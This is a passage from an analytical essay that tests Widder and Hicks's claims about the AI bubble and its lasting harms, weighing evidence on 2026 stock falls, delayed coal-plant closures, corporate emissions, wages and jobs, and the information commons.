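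Share prices eventually fell sharply. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, lost 6.7% in October 2026. On 5 November the broader Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026) linked the fall to fears that the Democrats' victories would bring tighter limits on building data centres. On 20 November the Composite lost another 5.3% and closed at 22,618, as Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) reported. Nvidia fell 14% that day after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. By 4 December the Composite had recovered to 24,187, still about an eighth below its October record.

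Investors kept buying some AI shares even during the rout. Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when the main American indexes hit seven-month lows. They lost about half of that gain the next day.

The essay's description of promoters slowly losing "their top spots on the NASDAQ" was poorly timed. Nvidia had just become the world's most valuable company, as Cahn noted in the article that Widder and Hicks cite. Nvidia later held the top place for nearly a year, until Apple passed it in July 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *Apple unseats Nvidia to become world's most valuable company* (2026).

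Nvidia regained the lead, but Apple took it back on 30 October. Apple had largely stayed out of the spending on AI, and The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026) attributes its rise partly to fears that this spending will not pay off. The remark about top places therefore came true two years late. But by 20 November Nvidia had lost more than 40% of its value in under seven weeks, an extremely swift devaluation for a company of that size.

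### Marcus and the case against him

In November 2026, Gary Marcus's *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) listed six-month falls of 29% for Nvidia, 35% for the software company Oracle and 54% for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. He wrote that these "sure look like a bubble popping". He thinks this is happening because AI companies all use similar methods, so none can keep a lead and competition drives prices down. He adds that Nvidia had been financing many of its own customers. If he is right, Nvidia's own money pays for some of its sales, which would shrink if it stopped lending to those customers and investing in them.

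Marcus concedes that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. His next forecast proved wrong within days. Three days before Anthropic's listing, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Game over, man* that selling the shares during an apparent crash "won't be easy".

A defender of the boom can accept that many investors will lose money and still deny that the hype is failing. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, and the systems can do things that almost nobody expected in 2024. Most of the immediate triggers for the fall in share prices had little to do with whether AI works. They included an election, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive and the reports about the company's accounting. Kash Rangan, one of the optimists in the Goldman report, had argued that this boom was safer than earlier ones because rich companies with huge customer bases were leading it. That argument is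 weaker now that free cash flow at Alphabet and Amazon has turned negative.

The revenue is the strongest point in this defence, but some of it may come from the hype. Covello said on a Goldman podcast, which Lichtenberg cites, that many companies adopting AI are losing more money on it than they were two years ago, and that fear of missing out drives buyers at every level. A firm that pays for AI because its rivals do adds to Anthropic's sales even if it gets nothing useful in return. The figures for 2027 should be more informative, because many of these firms will have had to decide by then whether to renew.

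### A test that could fail

A prediction of slow deflation with no date is very hard to refute, because its defenders can explain away rising prices by saying the process is slow and count any fall as confirmation. Covello gave a timeframe that can be checked. He put the wait for returns at 18 months to two years, and that period has passed.

Widder and Hicks wrote in the present tense, which committed them to the claim that the bubble was deflating in the summer of 2024. For investment, this was false. Cahn's estimate of the revenue required, which rises and falls with Nvidia's sales, went from $600 billion in June 2024 to $840 billion a year later. The falls of autumn 2026 don't make the claim true of 2024. Widder had in mind belief among businesspeople, and for that the claim may have been true for a few months, but the essay supports it with a handful of examples and no measurement over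 time.

A fair test for 2027 could use the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. A total between $370 billion and $740 billion would mean that investment had deflated in roughly the way the essay describes. A higher total would mean it had not deflated, and a lower one, less than half of the 2026 plans, would mean the bubble had popped. Because companies commit to data centres years ahead, the test might miss a change of mood that had already happened. Detecting that change would require asking the same managers every six months whether they expect AI to pay for itself within two years, and checking whether the share who say yes keeps falling.

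## The harms expected to outlast the bubble

Among the harms that Widder and Hicks expect to last, it helps to distinguish those that are physically permanent from those that are only hard to reverse, and those caused by hype from those that ordinary use would have caused anyway. A single case can include both permanent and reversible effects. If an exaggerated forecast keeps a coal plant open, the owner can still close it next year, but the coal already burned cannot be restored.

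### Coal plants

Widder and Hicks write that American plans to retire coal plants "have slowed by 40%". The figure is a change in a forecast by the research firm S&P Global Commodity Insights. According to the Financial Times' *AI’s thirst for electricity risks slowing US coal phaseout*, the firm expected 54 gigawatts of coal capacity to close by the end of the decade, 40% less than it had forecast a year earlier. One gigawatt is about the capacity of a large power station.

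Other measures changed less. The same firm expected closures to average 7.5 GW a year over the next decade, a quarter less than the previous decade's average of 10 GW. S&P Global found that utilities had cut their planned closures for 2025 to 2027 by 12.6% from 34.2 GW. Wamsted and Feaster (2024), in *Nowhere to go but down for U.S. coal capacity, generation*, chose not to lower their outlook. They counted 68.8 GW of capacity planned for closure or conversion to gas between 2025 and 2030.

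In the preprint, Widder and Hicks called the slowdown in coal plant retirements a direct result of AI hype. The edited version says only that politicians and lobbyists cited the need to win the "AI war", a claim that is easier to defend. Eric Holcomb, then governor of Indiana, uses the phrase in the Financial Times article *US slows plans to retire coal plants as power demand from AI*. His state was leading a group of 25 states in a lawsuit against federal pollution rules for power plants, so AI was one argument in a larger fight over regulation.

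A large slowdown did follow. At the start of 2025, US operators planned to close 8.5 GW of coal capacity that year, but they closed only 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, according to *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026) from the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Operators planned to close another 6.4 GW in 2026, but they probably fell behind again, since Hummer, in *New data insights*, counts only 4.9 GW of closures worldwide in the first half of that year.

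Federal emergency orders account for a little over half of the generating capacity that failed to close on schedule in 2025. The Department of Energy can order a plant to stay available for up to 90 days in an emergency, and it can renew the order. It issued such orders for five coal plants with a combined capacity of 3.2 GW. One was the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, which was due to shut in May 2025. A federal appeals court threw out one of the Campbell orders in September 2026 (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*), but the department issued a seventh in November. By then the owner had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

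Data centres were one of several reasons for keeping coal plants open. S&P Global (2025) also lists President Trump's policy of reviving coal, higher natural gas prices and a shortage of gas turbines, which take Siemens Energy about four years to deliver. Colorado let one coal unit run for an extra year because the unit beside it had broken down. Some of the abandoned closure dates may never have been firm. Inside Climate News' *Has Trump Changed the Retirement Plans for the Country's Largest Coal Plants?* explains that a Biden administration rule exempted plants closing before 2032 from new requirements. This gave owners a reason to announce early closure dates until Trump's election made the rule's repeal likely.

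Widder and Hicks's strongest example is the Clover plant in Virginia. In 2020 its owner, Dominion Energy, found that running it would be uneconomical under any future scenario and planned to close it by 2025. DeSmog (2025) reported that the company reversed course in 2023, after projecting that its demand from data centres would nearly quadruple by 2038.

Hype can add carbon that ordinary use would not, because utilities such as Dominion act on forecasts. A utility that expects a data centre keeps its coal plant open, even if the developer later cancels. The extra carbon comes from use if the data centre opens and its customers want what it sells, and from the exaggerated forecast if it never opens. Most of the demand that utilities forecast in 2023 and 2024 was for years that have not yet arrived, so it is too early to say how much of the carbon comes from each.

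### From delayed closures to carbon

Keeping a plant open does not always mean burning more coal. Howland (2026) reported in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?* that two of six power plants the department ordered to stay open in 2025 generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026.

Coal supplied 16% of American electricity in 2023 and 17% in 2025. In its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the EIA forecasts that coal's share will fall to 15% in 2027. The agency also expects renewables to meet most of the growth in demand, Walton (2026) reports in *As coal burn declines, rising power demand will be primarily met*. Canary Media reported in *Power sector emissions set to fall in US amid lower coal use* that the sector was on course to emit less carbon dioxide this year despite record demand. Evans (2026) found in *Trump has overseen larger coal decline than any other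 US president* that Trump has presided over more coal closures than any other president, despite his efforts to save coal.

Emissions might have fallen faster without the data centres, so these figures don't refute Widder and Hicks. The harm depends on what would have replaced the coal. A 1 GW coal plant running at half its capacity produces about 4.4 million megawatt-hours a year and emits roughly a tonne of carbon dioxide for each. Delaying its closure by a year adds about 4.4 million tonnes if wind farms would have replaced it, or about 2.6 million if the replacement would have been a gas plant emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour.

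For practical purposes, Widder and Hicks are right that the carbon is permanent. Machines can take carbon dioxide out of the air, but removing the 4.4 million tonnes would cost $2.2 billion at an assumed $500 a tonne.

Data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). Generative AI's share is smaller, since not all AI is generative. The IEA also found that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Developers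 will not build all of these projects, but utilities may already be planning for some that won't be built.

### Company climate goals

Widder and Hicks overstate when they write that Microsoft "walked back" its goal of becoming carbon negative, or removing more carbon than it emits, by 2030. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that the moon was now "five times as far away", but the company kept the goal in its 2025 sustainability report. That report put emissions 23.4% above their 2020 level, compared with the 30% the essay gives for 2023.

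The essay is also misleading about Google. Google stopped claiming to be carbon neutral when it stopped buying cheap offsets (payments for carbon savings elsewhere) in bulk. Dropping the claim did not in itself increase emissions. Widder and Hicks also say that Google pushed back its date for net-zero emissions, but the company set its 2030 target in 2021 and kept it in its 2024 environmental report. The real problem was Google's emissions, which were 48% higher in 2023 than in 2019.

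In the UVA School of Data Science interview, Hicks said that companies were missing or abandoning their climate goals because they believed "AI is the wave of the future". The essay itself calls those promises "already-imperiled". If a company was going to miss its target anyway, AI gave it an excuse and perhaps made the miss larger. Emissions from construction are better evidence against hype, because they occur before a data centre has any customers and remain even if too few come. Much of the increase in Microsoft's emissions came from its supply chain, including the steel and concrete in new data centres.

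### Pay and jobs

Widder and Hicks argue that the threat of replacement can hold down wages "however empty" it is. Suppose an employee's work is worth 100 to an employer. Neither has anything to fall back on if they don't agree, so they split the 100 evenly and the wage is 50.

Now a salesman persuades both the employer and the employee that a machine could do part of the job and leave the employer with 40. The employer will not accept less than 40, so only 60 remains to bargain over. They split that evenly, so the employer gets 70 and the wage falls to 30. Nobody has to use the machine, so the wage can fall even if the machine is worthless, as long as the employee believes in it and the employer appears to.

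In the same example, the harm could end if a competitor buys the machine and it fails, because the threat would disappear and the wage could return to 50 at the next negotiation. An employee who could earn 35 elsewhere would not have accepted 30. An empty threat therefore does the most damage to people with few alternatives, and it lasts only as long as it is believed. If the machine really is worth 40, the wage stays at 30, but then the loss comes from the technology rather than from hype.

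The essay's examples are weaker than its theory. It cites the illustrator Molly Crabapple, who expects demand for high-end human art to survive while editors replace many working illustrators with fast, cheap images. She made this forecast in 2023, and she had a stake in the matter as well as first-hand knowledge of the trade. The other example is SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which struck in 2023. Widder and Hicks think it won "meager protections" against AI and had to neglect other demands to get them. The union can raise those demands again when the contract expires, but its members won't recover what they would have earned in the meantime.

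Freelancers offer a better test because they renegotiate constantly. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) compared freelancers on Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the others, freelancers in the most affected occupations, such as writing, saw their monthly jobs fall by 2% and their earnings by 5.2%. Image generators had similar effects. Freelancers with strong records fared no better, which counts against Crabapple's hope that high-end work would be spared. Clients on Upwork can try the software before they hire anyone, so they seem to be replacing freelancers with it rather than just threatening to.

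The evidence on salaried jobs is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare workers within the same firms. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of pay and hours, and ruled out average effects on either of more than 2%.

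The two findings are compatible, since an average over all ages can hide a loss among the youngest. But neither fits the bargaining argument well. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that employers adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people and hardly changed pay. If empty threats were driving wages down widely, they should have found a larger effect on pay.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report names AI only as a possible cause. That caution is right, because the old trend is a guess about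 what would have happened, and interest rates had already risen steeply by the spring of 2023, when few firms were using generative AI seriously.

If hype did persuade managers to stop hiring, the harm would continue for a while after they stopped believing it. Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* that Canadians who graduated in recessions initially earned about 9% less, and that the gap took roughly ten years to close. By that measure, someone who missed a first job in 2024 could still be earning less in 2032, but would probably recover.

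### The information commons

Widder and Hicks discuss two harms to the information commons together. One is enclosure, in which companies take private control of shared material. The other is pollution, in which false or machine-made text crowds out reliable sources.

In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested putting glue on pizza to keep the cheese from sliding off. The idea came from an old joke on the forum Reddit. Google showed it as an answer above the ordinary search results, without the context that made it obviously a joke. Google could correct the answer within days. Widder and Hicks worry more about errors that nobody notices, which is reasonable, since a false statement about a drug dose is harder to recognize as wrong than advice to eat glue.

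Hype explains the pizza answer better than it explains most pollution. Google released the summaries before they were reliable, under pressure to keep up with its rivals. But people fill websites with machine-written articles because the articles cost almost nothing and attract advertising, and they would do so even if nobody had ever called AI inevitable.

In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran 65,000 English-language web articles through an AI detector and classified about half of the newest ones as machine-written. Detectors make mistakes, and many of the machine-written articles may be accurate. Their share had stopped growing by then, and Graphite found that people wrote 86% of the articles ranking in Google's results. A search engine can therefore keep much of the machine-written text out of its results, but only if its owner is willing to keep paying for the filtering.

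Enclosure is a less obvious fit, because a company that copies an encyclopedia leaves the original in place, while a landowner who fences a common keeps the villagers' sheep out. Copying becomes enclosure only if people then lose access to the original, which could happen if readers stop visiting and the source can no longer support itself. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, and it blamed AI answers and social video. The Pew Research Center tracked 900 Americans' searches in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that difference may come from the kinds of questions that trigger a summary.

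Website owners can also restrict access themselves. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, began blocking AI crawlers (programs that copy pages automatically) by default for new customers. Blocking protects publishers' income, but it favours companies that copied the web early or can afford licences. A university starting a language model now would find less of the web open to it than OpenAI did in 2020. This harm could outlast the bubble even if every AI company stopped copying, because publishers would have little reason to remove the blocks.

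Two early American rulings gave copyright owners less than Widder and Hicks might have hoped. In June 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. Two days later another judge found for Meta, while warning that authors with better evidence of damage to their market might win. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. The settlement shows that courts can make companies pay for part of what they took, but it did not require Anthropic to withdraw the models it had already trained.

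### Who pays and who benefits

Widder and Hicks count only the losses from generative AI. A defender of the technology can accept all these harms and reply that they have to be weighed against the benefits. Suppose that in one year an illustrator loses $10,000 in commissions and a thousand small charities each save $50 on pictures. Together they are $40,000 better off, and it would be odd to count only the illustrator's loss.

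But the charities do not compensate the illustrator. The gain could be several times the loss and still leave one person much poorer, without any say in it. Electricity customers may be in a similar position. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, warn that relying more on fossil fuels could raise household bills. Households would pay the increase whether or not anyone in them uses a chatbot. This is a good argument for compensating people who lose out, but a weaker one for having less AI.

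The benefits of generative AI also cannot justify the harms that come from hype alone. If a coal plant runs in anticipation of a data centre that is never built, its carbon emissions bring none of those benefits.

### Radium and leaded petrol

Widder and Hicks compare generative AI with radium and leaded petrol, whose damage took decades of regulation to roll back. The comparison is more hopeful than the line that the carbon "can't be unburned". The United States began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Average blood lead levels in young children fell by more than 90% between the late 1970s and the 2010s, partly because lead was also removed from paint and food cans.

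Government regulation made later workers and children safer, but it could not undo all the earlier harm. Lead from car exhausts is still in the soil beside old roads, and people it harmed as children did not recover. Many women who painted watch dials with radium in the 1910s and 1920s died of it, and radium takes 1,600 years to lose half its radioactivity.

Leaded petrol and radium paint both worked, and still did harm. Lead stopped engines from knocking, and radium paint glowed in the dark. Salesmen exaggerated the virtues of radium, especially in health tonics, but the dial painters would have been just as ill if every advertisement had been accurate. Both examples are therefore better evidence that useful products can do lasting damage than that hype does. They also suggest that waiting for people to lose faith in a technology is a poor way to limit its harm, since drivers never lost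 faith in leaded petrol and governments had to ban it.
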